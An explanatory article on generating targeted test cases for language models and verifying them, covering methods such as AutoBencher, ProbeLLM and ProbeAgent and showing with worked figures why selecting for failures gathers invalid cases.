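# Generating test cases that target a model's weaknesses, and verifying that they are valid

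## What a targeted test case is and how the generation loop works

People test language models by asking them questions and comparing their answers with trusted ones. Most sets of test questions, called benchmarks, are fixed. They become less useful over time because models improve until they answer nearly every question correctly, and because the questions leak into the training data of later models. One response is targeted test generation, in which a second model or an ordinary program writes new questions aimed at the areas where the tested model makes mistakes.

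People use the generated test cases in three ways. The first is to find weaknesses before users run into them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), for example, searches for offensive replies from a chatbot. The second is to tune a prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with each input. *SIPDO* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt in response to the cases it fails on. The third is to train models on the cases. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to set hard problems for another to learn from.

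When a model's answer doesn't match the expected answer, the model may be wrong. But the question may also be ambiguous or lack the information needed to answer it, or the expected answer may be wrong. Anyone who generates thousands of tests needs a way to distinguish these cases.

### The basic terms

A *test case* is an input paired with either a reference answer or a checker, which is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. The *target model* is the model being tested for weaknesses. The same model with a different prompt counts as a different target, because the prompt may well be causing the weakness. The *generator* is the model or program that writes new test cases, and the *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a generated case before anyone uses it.

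Grading the target's output is separate from verifying the test case, although researchers use the word "verifier" loosely. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it for the function that compares the target's output with the reference answer, which is grading. A mismatch between the two is an *apparent failure*, whichever answer is wrong. Recurring failures with a common cause make up a *failure mode*. Developers are usually looking for failure modes, because a single wrong answer gives them little to fix.

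### From human question writers to generators

People wrote the first targeted test cases. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a live reading-comprehension model would get wrong. Several other groups had used this method in the few years before. A worker read a short passage, typed a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then gave its own answer, and the software measured how much the wording of the two answers overlapped. If the overlap was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again; otherwise the question went forward. The group repeated this with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat the weakest model 59.4% of the time and the strongest 44.0%.

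This stage already included verification. Three more people tried to answer each question in the validation and test portions, and a question was kept if at least one of them gave the original answer. About 88% of the questions written against the weakest model passed, and 83% of those written against the strongest. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also throw out good questions, presumably because three non-experts may all fail to answer a hard one.

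Paying people to write every question is expensive, so researchers soon began using language models to write them. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) trained a generator on human-written questions, including the adversarial ones, and used it to produce many more. Crowdworkers fooled a reading model 8.8% of the time when it had been trained on the extra questions, compared with 17.6% when it had not.

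Perez and colleagues then generated test cases with a language model instead of writing them by hand. They prompted the model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, sampled half a million questions, and put them to the chatbot. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The questions had no reference answers, so the classifier served as the checker.

### One round of the loop

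To illustrate the steps, suppose an online shop uses a model to sort refund requests. The prompt contains the shop's policy (customers may claim up to and including day 30, and day 1 is the day after delivery) and asks the model to answer yes or no to whether a request falls within the limit. The target is the model with that prompt.

The generator first proposes a case, such as a request in which the parcel arrived on 1 March and the customer asks for a refund on 31 March, which is day 30. It chooses this date to test whether the target tends to count the delivery day as day 1. A target that did so would be one day out on every request but would still give the right verdict on day 29 and day 31, so only a request on day 30 would reveal the mistake.

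A generator can look for a weakness by guessing at typical errors or by starting from an observed failure. *StressEval* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. An analyser model reads a wrong answer and fills in a "difficulty card" with the reasoning step that failed and the feature of the input that triggered the error. In one example, the target model has to find the cheaper of two plans, one priced monthly and the other yearly, and it compares the figures without converting them. The generator then builds new cases based on the card.

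The case also needs a reference answer. By the shop's policy 2 March is day 1, so 31 March is day 30 and the answer is yes. A few lines of date arithmetic can supply that. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for mathematics, where the generator writes code along with each question and the code's output becomes the answer. For factual questions, the generator gets Wikipedia articles that the target does not. Both methods give the generator an advantage over the target, without which it could hardly set questions harder than it could answer itself. Yu and colleagues' generator instead draws the answer first and then writes an input to fit it.

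The verifier then checks whether the case is valid. An *exact verifier* decides by computation, execution or proof. In the shop's case, a program could recount the days, but it would not detect that the policy is vague, because whoever wrote the program would already have chosen a starting day. A *model judge* is a language model asked whether the case is valid. Verifiers can make two kinds of error: a *false acceptance* keeps an invalid case, and a *false rejection* discards a valid one. The pass rate alone doesn't show how often either occurs. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used a series of automatic gates that accepted 4,473 of 5,673 generated candidates (78.9%), but an independent check would be needed to find out how many of those decisions were right.

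Only now does the case go to the target. Suppose the target answers no. The grader compares this with the reference answer, yes, and records an apparent failure. For a target *f*, an input *x*, a reference answer *y\**(*x*) and a grader *V* that returns 1 for a correct output, the definition in Huang and colleagues amounts to:

fail(*x*) = 1 if *V*(*f*(*x*), *y\**(*x*)) = 0, and fail(*x*) = 0 otherwise.

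The formula takes the reference answer as given. If *y\**(*x*) is wrong, fail(*x*) can equal 1 for a target that was right.

The system stores the input, the reference answer, the output and the failure flag, and uses this history to choose the next case. Formally, a policy π draws the next input given the history *H*ₜ of inputs and flags so far, written *x*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *H*ₜ). The policy can choose an input similar to one that failed or move to a new topic. For the shop, similar inputs would cover other months (delivery on 1 April, request on 1 May) and the neighbouring days. If the target fails on day 30 across many months but gets days 29 and 31 right, the shop has found a failure mode with a likely cause.

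The shop also needs the day-31 cases because the right answer to every day-30 request is yes, so a prompt that approved everything would pass a test set made up only of those requests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, warns against one-sided test sets for this reason. If the shop rewrites its prompt, it will also want a *held-out test*, such as a batch of real requests that were not used in generation, tuning or selection. *Transfer* is the extent to which a gain on generated cases also appears on held-out data, or with other models or optimisers.

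If the policy said only that refunds are available "within 30 days", it would be unclear whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and whether the delivery day counts. Two careful clerks could then reach opposite verdicts on the request of 31 March. The case would therefore be invalid, and the target's "no" would not be a demonstrable mistake, even though the request, the reference answer and the target's answer are all unchanged.

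Anthropic's practical test for this is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists applied a similar rule when they audited benchmark questions. They treated a missing assumption as a fault in the question if the intended answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it unambiguously. The shop has still learned that its policy needs another sentence, but it would be a mistake to adjust the prompt until the target answers yes.

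### What a case can have or lack

This table uses the refund prompt again to distinguish the properties that people want from a test case. The first row has the shortened policy, and the other rows have the full one. These cases are also invented.

| Property | Meaning | A refund case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Well posed | The input determines one answer | The policy gives "30 days" and no starting day |
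| Correctly labelled | The reference answer is right | The generator miscounts day 30 and files "no" |
| On task | The case tests what the prompt is for | The customer asks who pays the return postage |
| Realistic | The input resembles what the target will meet in use | The customer hides the dates in a rhyming riddle |
| Difficult | The target often fails | The request arrives on day 3 |
| Robust | The reference answer survives independent checking, and the failure recurs on repeated runs and close variants | The target fails once in ten runs, and never when the month changes |

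A *valid* test case is well posed, on task and correctly labelled. The last condition, *label correctness*, can fail even when everything else looks fine. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports a manual check of 30 generated questions from each of six versions of its generator, in which 70% to 93% were valid, depending on the version. The most common fault was a fluent question whose right answer differed from the one the generator had based it on. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but a check for grammar and clarity would have missed most of the bad cases.

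A valid test case can still be unrealistic or unimportant. For example, the shop could learn very little about its customers from a valid riddle about refund dates. Perez and colleagues required well-formed natural language because they wanted failures that users might encounter, whereas some earlier search methods had produced near-gibberish. Li and colleagues addressed importance separately by allowing only topics from a list of salient ones, such as those whose Wikipedia pages get enough views.

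Unlike the other properties, difficulty depends on the target's behaviour, so measuring it requires running the target and counting the errors. Li and colleagues define a dataset's difficulty as one minus the best model's accuracy on it. The difficulty level assigned when an item is generated cannot replace this measurement. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tag each generated item with a declared difficulty level, then compare that level with models' performance. They separately record whether the item is meant as a trap, since a trick question can be quite shallow.

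By contrast, whether a case is well posed, on task and correctly labelled does not depend on the target's answer. The two versions of the refund policy produced identical failures, so examining the failures could not distinguish them. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the policy text, a calculation or a second reader. This is also why a loop that keeps only failures tends to accumulate invalid cases. Chen and colleagues criticize automatically refreshed benchmarks for often becoming harder but less answerable.

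The pipeline in *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark for sign language translation, tests difficulty and validity separately. Language models first try to answer each multiple-choice question without the sentence it is about, and the pipeline keeps only the questions that remain difficult for them. Another model then answers these questions with the sentence provided, and the pipeline discards any it gets wrong. This second step removes ambiguous questions, but also valid ones that are too hard for that model.

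The physics audit shows how misleading failure can be on its own. Ansari and colleagues examined 152 cases from three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and examinations. In each case, every attempt by a strong model had been marked wrong. They attributed four cases to the model. Many of the others were grading faults, such as a program failing to recognise that P/(3√6) and √6P/18 are equal. But on the one benchmark whose grading included a model judge, 18 of 22 cases came from defective questions or reference answers. Nobody had generated these questions to defeat a model, so the proportions may not hold for generated tests.

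A very high failure rate is a warning that a test case may be invalid. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely broken than the model incapable. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. In the three that the study reproduces, the models agreed with one another and disagreed with the answer key, which is a more specific sign of a broken question. One of the three referred to a figure that the dataset did not contain. The study treats such questions as candidates for review, which seems right because no clinician had reviewed them and the twelve models could share a mistake.

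Finally, robustness requires both kinds of check. Bartolo and colleagues retrained their models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. By construction, the original BERT, the middle of their three models, matched none of the reference answers in its own adversarial set exactly. Its retrained copies matched 19.7% on average. So about a fifth of the questions had exposed errors specific to one training run, and a developer who built a repair around those questions would have been responding to noise.

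In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' failures recur. They wrote questions that are easy for people, kept those that some model had got wrong at least once, and added close variants of each to form a family. At least three out of four people could solve the original question in 251 families, but an audit removed 115 of these for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading trouble or variants that had drifted from the original. On the remaining 136, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right, across four tries on each of four versions. Many of the remaining failures are therefore intermittent. Such errors matter to a shop that handles thousands of refunds a day, though a single failure is weak evidence about their cause.

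## How generators search for a model's failures

Every generated test case costs money to write, answer and grade. A strong target model gets most ordinary questions right, so a generator that chose topics at random would waste most of that money. Search methods instead use the results so far to guide what to ask next. Early methods choose between topics, while later ones start from specific questions the target got wrong.

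### Searching over topics

AutoBencher, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, turns a wish list for a benchmark into a score. The user names a broad domain such as history. A language model proposes short descriptions of possible datasets ("important events in World War II" is one), and the search looks for the description *c* with the highest value of

*J*(*c*) = novelty + β₁ · difficulty + β₂ · separability,

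provided that *c* is on the list of salient topics. For factual questions, that means a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views. Difficulty is, as before, the best model's error rate. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, since a dataset on which all models score about the same can't rank them reliably. For novelty, Li and colleagues use a regression to predict each model's accuracy on the new dataset from its accuracy on older ones. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies, so it is close to zero when the older benchmarks already predict the ranking. They set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 to bring the three terms to a similar scale.

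AutoBencher's search runs for eight rounds. In each round, the generator model proposes five topic descriptions, writes 50 questions for each and records how accurately one candidate model answers them. Before the next round, it receives all earlier descriptions and accuracies. If the candidate scored 0.9 on World War II and 0.7 on the history of science, the next proposals can move towards science. Measuring novelty and separability requires running every model, so AutoBencher calculates the full score once, at the end. A run costs about $15.

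The feedback made the questions much harder. In history, the best model's error rate was 10% on human-written tests, 26% on AutoBencher's questions generated without the feedback and 44% on those generated with it. In science, the error rates were 40%, 14% and 47.5%. Li and colleagues say that the gains held in every domain, but their results table shows an error rate of 11% on multilingual questions, against 61% on the human-written set.

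The search also found surprising gaps, such as Gemini Pro ranking 16th on questions about Fordism despite ranking sixth on average on human-written economics tests. Crowdworkers who checked the answers found 5% wrong overall, with the highest error rate in science (7.2%).

A question can still be bad when its expected answer is correct. Gemini Pro also did badly on the Permian extinction, and one of the published questions from that set is "What is the 13C/12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?", with the expected answer "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". Someone with the Wikipedia article open could probably work out what the question means, but the target model isn't given the article.

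### Guessing the missing skill

We can know that a model does badly on Fordism without knowing what it gets wrong. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) start from individual failures and try to identify the skill the model is weak in.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct attempted each problem in MATH, an existing benchmark, five times, and only the problems it got wrong every time were kept. This removes most of the occasional slips. A program called Hypogenic then had another language model propose explanations for the failures, for example that Llama struggles with modular arithmetic and divisibility. Hypogenic scores an explanation by the share of problems whose outcome it predicts correctly. The data must include problems that Llama solved, because otherwise the explanation "it fails at everything" would get a perfect score.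 Finally, a model wrote new problems that require the suspected skill.

Llama also wrote these problems, and it produced more flawed ones in the areas where it was weakest. Fu and colleagues filtered out the invalid and ambiguous problems by comparing the answers of three stronger models and checking those answers by hand.

They tested ten possible explanations for Llama's failures, with 20 problems each. Llama solved 45% of the problems on modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% on the original benchmark. The 95% interval for 9 correct answers out of 20 is about 26% to 66%, so the difference is probably real, even though this was the lowest of ten results. But Llama solved 90% or more of the problems in six of the ten sets, so most of the explanations led to problems that were easier for it than the original benchmark.

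Hypogenic's scores helped identify the better explanations. Fu and colleagues tried five ways of dividing mathematics into skills and took the two highest-scoring explanations from each. In all five pairs, the higher-scoring explanation led to harder problems, although in two pairs the gap was a single problem.

Even the 45% result doesn't prove that modular arithmetic causes the failures. Fu and colleagues point out that the model may be reacting to the wording, losing track during a long solution, or failing at another skill the problems require. The comparison with MATH also can't separate the effect of the proposed explanation from the effect of the generator itself. Testing Llama on problems that the same generator wrote without an explanation would help separate the two.

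### Searching a tree of test cases

ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, keeps its test cases in a tree. Each node holds one case and the target's result on it. The first nodes are benchmark questions that the target already got wrong. The generator expands a node by writing a new question based on it and adding that question as a child.

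There are two such trees, one for local search and one for broad search. In local search (called Micro), the generator makes a small change to the question, such as replacing a name or a quantity. For the refund shop, it would move the delivery from March to April. In broad search (Macro), the program first groups the questions asked so far by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then shows the generator the most central question from each group and asks for one on a different topic. For the shop, that might be a question about an order that arrived in two parcels on different days. A risk of broad search is that the new topic may fall outside the shop's policy, as split deliveries might.

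The generator can run Python code and search the web while it writes the question and works out the answer. If its code crashes, it receives the error message and can try again up to three times before the program drops the case. According to the project's code page, Huang and colleagues mainly use web search for broad exploration and rewording for local changes, and they use Python for both.

At each step the program has to choose which branch to extend. For a child *v* of a node *u*, it calculates

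score(*v*) = *E*(*v*) / *N*(*v*) + β √( ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*) ).

*N* is the number of times the search has passed through a node to produce a new case, and *E* is the number of those cases that the target failed, so the first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and β sets its weight. Such scores are called upper confidence bounds (UCB) and come from the mathematics of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

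Suppose that a node has 13 visits, β is 1, and there are two branches on different topics. The target has failed 6 out of 10 questions on the first topic and 1 out of 3 on the second:

- first topic: 6/10 + √(ln 13 / 10) ≈ 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11
- second topic: 1/3 + √(ln 13 / 3) ≈ 0.33 + 0.92 = 1.26

The search chooses the second topic, despite its lower failure rate, because three tries are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If the target answers the next question correctly, the second topic's score drops to about 1.06 and the search returns to the first. With β at 0.2, the search would have chosen the first topic straight away, since it would have scored 0.70 against 0.52 for the second.

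The program uses the same formula to choose between broad and local search. It then works down the chosen tree until it reaches a node with room for another child. Once the target has answered the new question, the program adds one to *N* for every node on the path, and also adds one to *E* for each if the target failed.

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, generating 100 cases from each of five benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B failed 71% to 90% of the questions and GPT-oss-20b failed 31% to 46%. In a separate comparison of model generations, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2. Two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, produced error rates of 35% to 67% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the comparison is only a rough guide because PAIR was a method for attacking models' safeguards.

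Five annotators checked a sample of ProbeLLM's cases. They judged about 94% of the reference answers correct and 96% of the questions unambiguous, and they agreed with the automatic grader every time. A 6% error rate in the answers matters more when the target fails 29% of the questions than when it fails 80%. The annotators were all computer science students, and they may not have been able to spot wrong answers on the more specialised topics in the search against GPT-5.2, such as hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance spectroscopy.

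Huang and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with two other generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama-3.3-70B. All four targets failed more often on Llama's questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, failed 56% of them on average but only 31% of Claude's. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with different generators. But it would be odd for the weaker model to be better at finding weaknesses, and a simpler explanation is that more of its questions or answers were wrong. Having people check each generator's questions and answers would show whether this is the case.

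### Grouping failures by the kind of mistake

A list of several hundred failed questions is hard to act on, so ProbeLLM sorts them into groups. Huang and colleagues have a language model describe how the target's output differs from the reference answer, and embed that description along with the question. Embedding the question alone would group all the chemistry questions together, regardless of what went wrong. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups among the combined embeddings and leaves out the other cases.

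Another model describes each group based on a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right. The pairs keep the description from being too broad. For the refund shop, a success on day 29 paired with a failure on day 30 would rule out the description "bad at dates".

To test the groups, annotators tried to pick the odd one out of sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another. They succeeded 93% of the time. However, the algorithm left 32% to 50% of the cases ungrouped, depending on the target.

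The grouping also relies on the reference answers being correct. When a reference answer is wrong, the model that describes the mismatch will describe a mistake the target never made. A generator that keeps making the same error could therefore produce a coherent group of its own mistakes, and the odd-one-out test would probably not reveal it.

### How much the search rule matters

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, ProbeLLM's formula settles on the branches with the highest failure rates. The proof relies on a standard result that limits how often the search picks a worse branch. After *n* visits, the expected number is at most

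8 ln *n* / Δ² + 1 + π²/3,

where Δ is the difference between the two failure rates. For *n* = 100 and Δ = 0.3 this comes to about 414. Since the experiments had only 100 steps per benchmark, the guarantee says nothing about them, and whether the formula helps is a question for experiment.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested a similar formula on assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts. In their system, a language model called the planner decides which kind of reasoning to test next, such as working out who said what or listing every decision. The planner receives the results of earlier questions but not the transcript. Another model writes the questions, and a grader scores the assistant's answers for accuracy and completeness.

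With 200 questions per run, the full system found a fault in 7.1% of the answers. The rate fell to 2.9% when the system chose the kinds of reasoning at random, and to 4.5% when it wrote all 200 questions at once. Removing the UCB scores but keeping the planner gave 6.2%, a difference from the full system that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Most of the benefit seems to come from having a model read the earlier results and adjust its plan. The full system and the random version found equally few faults in the first round, but by the fifteenth the full system was ahead by a factor of 3.5.

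Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) dropped the formula in *ProbeAgent*, which instead picks the category with the fewest tests so far. Each test takes a lot of resources to build, so a search may include only a few dozen. They calculate that after 30 tests, the formula would give a branch with two tries a bonus of about 1.3. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bonus would outweigh any failure rate measured so far.

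Counting failures can also reward a search for finding the same mistake repeatedly. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) score tests higher if they differ from earlier ones. Nearly all their guided searches found more failures than random search. The searches that rewarded variety found fewer failures than the other guided searches but more types of failure, in every application they tested. A developer who plans to fix the problems would usually prefer to find more types, though neither count measures what share of real requests would be affected.

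Many of the failures a search finds are specific to the model it was run on. Khairy and colleagues tested other models on questions that had exposed faults in one assistant. The weaker GPT models also failed about half of the questions that GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three targets, had failed. GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that the weaker models had failed. A test set built against an old model will therefore miss many of its successor's faults and include many questions that are too easy for the successor.

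### When a failure is a real weakness

ProbeLLM uses local search to try to show that a failure is part of a pattern. Huang and colleagues argue that if the target fails each variant of a question with probability at least *p*, then *n* variants will produce at least one more failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, this is 83%. They count one further failure as confirmation of a failure mode. But a target that failed 30% of all questions for unrelated reasons would give the same result. Showing a common cause requires identifying the cause and checking that the same mistake recurs when that cause is present.

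ProbeAgent searches for failures in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes information to the model and controls when it stops. An agent's failures are harder to interpret than a wrong answer. If a report is missing at the end of a task, the agent may have been unable to do the calculation, or it may have done it but failed to save the file.

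The process starts with a benchmark task that the agent has failed. A builder model turns it into a new test with four parts: a working environment, an instruction, a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution. The test has to pass three checks before the agent sees it:

1. The reference solution succeeds, and an agent that does nothing fails.
2. The source code of the checker is open to inspection, with no hidden or external conditions.
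3. A separate reviewing agent, which can read the files but not change them, compares the instruction with the checker and looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions.

If the agent then fails the test, a model reads the record of the agent's actions and proposes an explanation that covers what the mistake was, when it happened, what triggered it and what the agent should have done. In the example of the missing report, the agent calculated a total and stopped, although the task required a file.

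The builder now writes new tasks, called siblings, that keep the suspected trigger and change the setting. If the original task was to analyse a spreadsheet and save a report, a sibling might ask for a database query and a file in a different format. Each sibling must pass the same three checks. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a model judge decides whether the agent has repeated the original mistake. A different mistake, such as a wrong total, doesn't count.

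A sibling counts as a recurrence if the mistake appears in at least one of the attempts. ProbeAgent then sorts the explanations by the share of siblings in which this happened. Huang and colleagues had 239 proposed explanations from their ProbeAgent runs and tested 119 of them, with these results:

| Verdict | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | At least three siblings, and the mistake recurs in two-thirds or more | 20 |
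| Weak | At least three siblings, and it recurs in some but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | At least three siblings, and it never recurs | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and only 21% met the two-thirds rule. Each was a plausible account of a failure on a validated test, but a developer who changed the agent in response would often be fixing a problem that had occurred only once.

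The verdicts are less definite than their names suggest. Because one recurrence in three attempts is enough, the rule can pass mistakes that are fairly uncommon. If an agent makes a mistake on 30% of its attempts, independently each time, the mistake will appear at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and will meet the two-thirds rule over three siblings about 73% of the time. Conversely, a mistake that occurs on 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of not appearing in any of nine attempts, and would then be wrongly counted as task-specific. A mistake may also fail to recur because the explanation was wrong about the trigger, so the siblings preserved the wrong thing.

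Siblings also can't show what happens without the suspected trigger, because they all contain it. An agent that often stopped early on any kind of task would pass the two-thirds rule whatever trigger the explanation named.

The missing test is to keep the setting and remove the trigger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers edit one feature of the input and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. They count the proposed cause as supported if the rate changes and refuted if it stays the same. In one case, a model explained each step of a short random-number function correctly, then gave the wrong range for the function's output 87% of the time. With a rate that stable, it is easy to see whether an edit changes it. For the refund shop, siblings would be day-30 requests for other products and months, and the edit would move one of those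 requests to day 29.

### What ProbeAgent's failure descriptions rest on

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from 14 tasks in ten benchmarks. They collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments. They counted each diagnosed mistake as a failure, so one attempt can contain several. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 143 failures with one harness and 37 with another, but the totals can't be used to rank the agents because some searches went further than others.

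ProbeAgent groups the failures by linking pairs with similar explanations, and a model judge decides the doubtful pairs. Linking can put two failures with little in common in the same group because both resemble a third. In a trial on 961 failures, it put 650 of them into a single group. Huang and colleagues therefore split any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to the failures outside it. With this rule, a model judge confirmed 92% of the assignments of new failures to groups, compared with 78% without it.

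The result was 565 groups. For 536 of them, a model wrote a description that fitted every case in the group and none of the nearest cases outside it. Some descriptions are specific enough to act on. In one group of five failures, the agent kept planning a call it had to make and never made it. Another description, based on 11 failures, is that the checker rejects work that leaves files outside the permitted area. That is a weakness of the agents only if they had been told which files they could leave.

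Two annotators compared 30 failures with their assigned descriptions and accepted 90.0% of the descriptions on average. They also correctly rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that belonged to other groups. So the descriptions are mostly accurate about what happened in each failure, but the annotators did not assess whether the mistake would happen again.

For most groups, there is little evidence that the failure would recur. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure. Nearly all of these have a description, but they are not failure modes in the usual sense of a recurring error. Only 27 groups include failures from more than one combination of model and harness. ProbeAgent had run sibling tests for members of 161 groups. In 33 of those, about 6% of all groups, the verdict was agent behaviour, which means that ProbeAgent tested for recurrence and found it.

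### Invalid tests that run correctly

ProbeAgent's records also show that a generator can produce many bad tests when it has to build a whole environment. Over 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed the first check, either because the reference solution didn't work or because doing nothing was enough to pass. The reviewing agent then rejected another 638 as invalid, which was 58% of those that had passed the first check.

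The most common fault, noted in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. For example, a checker might confirm that a report exists and has the right headings without looking at the figures. The reference solution passes because it does the job properly, and the inactive agent fails because it writes no report. Neither writes a report with invented figures, so running them can't expose the problem.

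Other faults would make a competent agent fail. In 255 rounds the checker enforced a requirement that the instruction didn't mention, and in 220 the instruction left out a rule that the agent needed. In another case, the builder was supposed to adapt a question about which scientist first predicted thinking machines, but it produced an unrelated code-editing task. Such a task can test the wrong thing even if it has a working solution and a matching checker.

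The second check, which inspected the checker's source, rejected nothing. In 59 rounds, the reviewer later found conditions it couldn't inspect, so this check seems to have added little.

It isn't clear how many of the 638 rejections were right. The reviewer was the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6, in a separate session, and Huang and colleagues don't report a human check of the rejected tests. They did check by hand a random sample of 20 environments that ProbeAgent had accepted, and six were flawed. One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had ambiguous output formats. Some checkers, for instance, required exact spacing that the instruction never specified. With a sample of 20, the true share of flawed environments among those accepted could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

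An ambiguous format doesn't always cause a failure, since an agent may happen to choose the expected one. Huang and colleagues classified 940 of the failures, attributed 1.9% to formatting and 3.1% to the harness, and considered the other 95% genuine. This suggests that ambiguous formats caused few of the failures. It is weaker evidence that the expected answers were right, because a correct result that the checker rejects looks much like an agent's mistake.

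## Why selecting for failure gathers invalid examples

Even if a generator writes very few invalid test cases, half of the failures collected can be invalid. A search for failures keeps the cases where the target's output differs from the reference answer, and a good target's output will nearly always differ from a wrong reference answer.

### How the invalid share grows

Let *e* be the share of generated cases that are invalid, *f* the target's failure rate on valid cases and *g* its apparent failure rate on invalid ones. Invalid cases that look like failures then make up a share *eg* of everything generated, and genuine failures make up (1 − *e*)*f*, so

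invalid share of apparent failures = *eg* / (*eg* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 cases and 5% are invalid, about the share of wrong answers that crowdworkers found in AutoBencher's questions. The target fails 5% of the valid cases and appears to fail 90% of the invalid ones. The list of failures contains 475 valid cases and 450 invalid ones, so 49% of it is invalid. If the developer improves the target until it fails only 1% of valid cases, the 475 genuine failures fall to 95 but the 450 invalid ones remain, so the invalid share rises to 83% even though the generator is no worse than before.

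The generator may well also produce more invalid examples as its questions get harder, because their reference answers are more likely to be wrong. In R-Zero, which trains one model to write difficult problems for another, the share of correct reference answers fell from round to round.

The value of *g* depends on what is wrong with the case. If a question has two possible readings, the target may pick the generator's reading half the time. With *g* at 50%, the invalid share in the first example falls from 49% to 34%. A target built on the same model as the generator may also repeat the generator's mistakes and give the same wrong answers. Those cases count as successes, so they stay in the test set but don't appear in the list of failures.

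Running the target again and keeping only the failures that recur can raise the share of invalid examples. This removes the target's occasional errors, but a target that answers correctly is marked wrong every time if the reference answer is wrong. If half of the 475 genuine failures recur and all 450 invalid ones do, the invalid share rises from 49% to 65%.

### What a verifier changes

If a verifier accepts a share *a* of valid cases and a share *b* of invalid ones, the formula becomes

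*egb* / (*egb* + (1 − *e*)*fa*).

If the verifier keeps 95% of genuine failures (*a*) and 10% of invalid cases (*b*), about 451 genuine failures and 45 invalid cases remain from the first example, and the invalid share falls from 49% to 9%. With the improved target, the same verifier leaves 90 genuine failures and 45 invalid cases, so a third of the list is still invalid.

This calculation assumes that the verifier is as accurate on the cases the target fails as on the others. That is often untrue, because questions that are hard for the target tend to be hard for the verifier too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that as problems get harder, language models reject more correct answers, while their ability to spot wrong answers shows no consistent trend. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had worked out its own answer and got it wrong. The experiment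 tested the checking of answers, not test cases, but a verifier that solves each question again would have the same problem.

Using several verifiers helps less than expected because models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), nine leading model judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 16 model configurations each attempted a problem about effective gravity three times. They returned the same wrong value in 27 of the 48 runs, so a majority vote would have replaced the textbook's answer with an error.

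Suppose that, among the cases the target fails, the verifier accepts 60% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones. The invalid share in the first example then rises from 9% to 32%. A developer therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rates on apparent failures as well as on a random sample of generated cases.

### The effect in a fully checked collection

Measuring the selection effect directly requires checking all the cases, including those that models get right. Guo (2026) could do this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with the object they show, in *Hard or Mislabeled?* because two earlier projects had relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images. According to the relabelling that Guo mainly relies on, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

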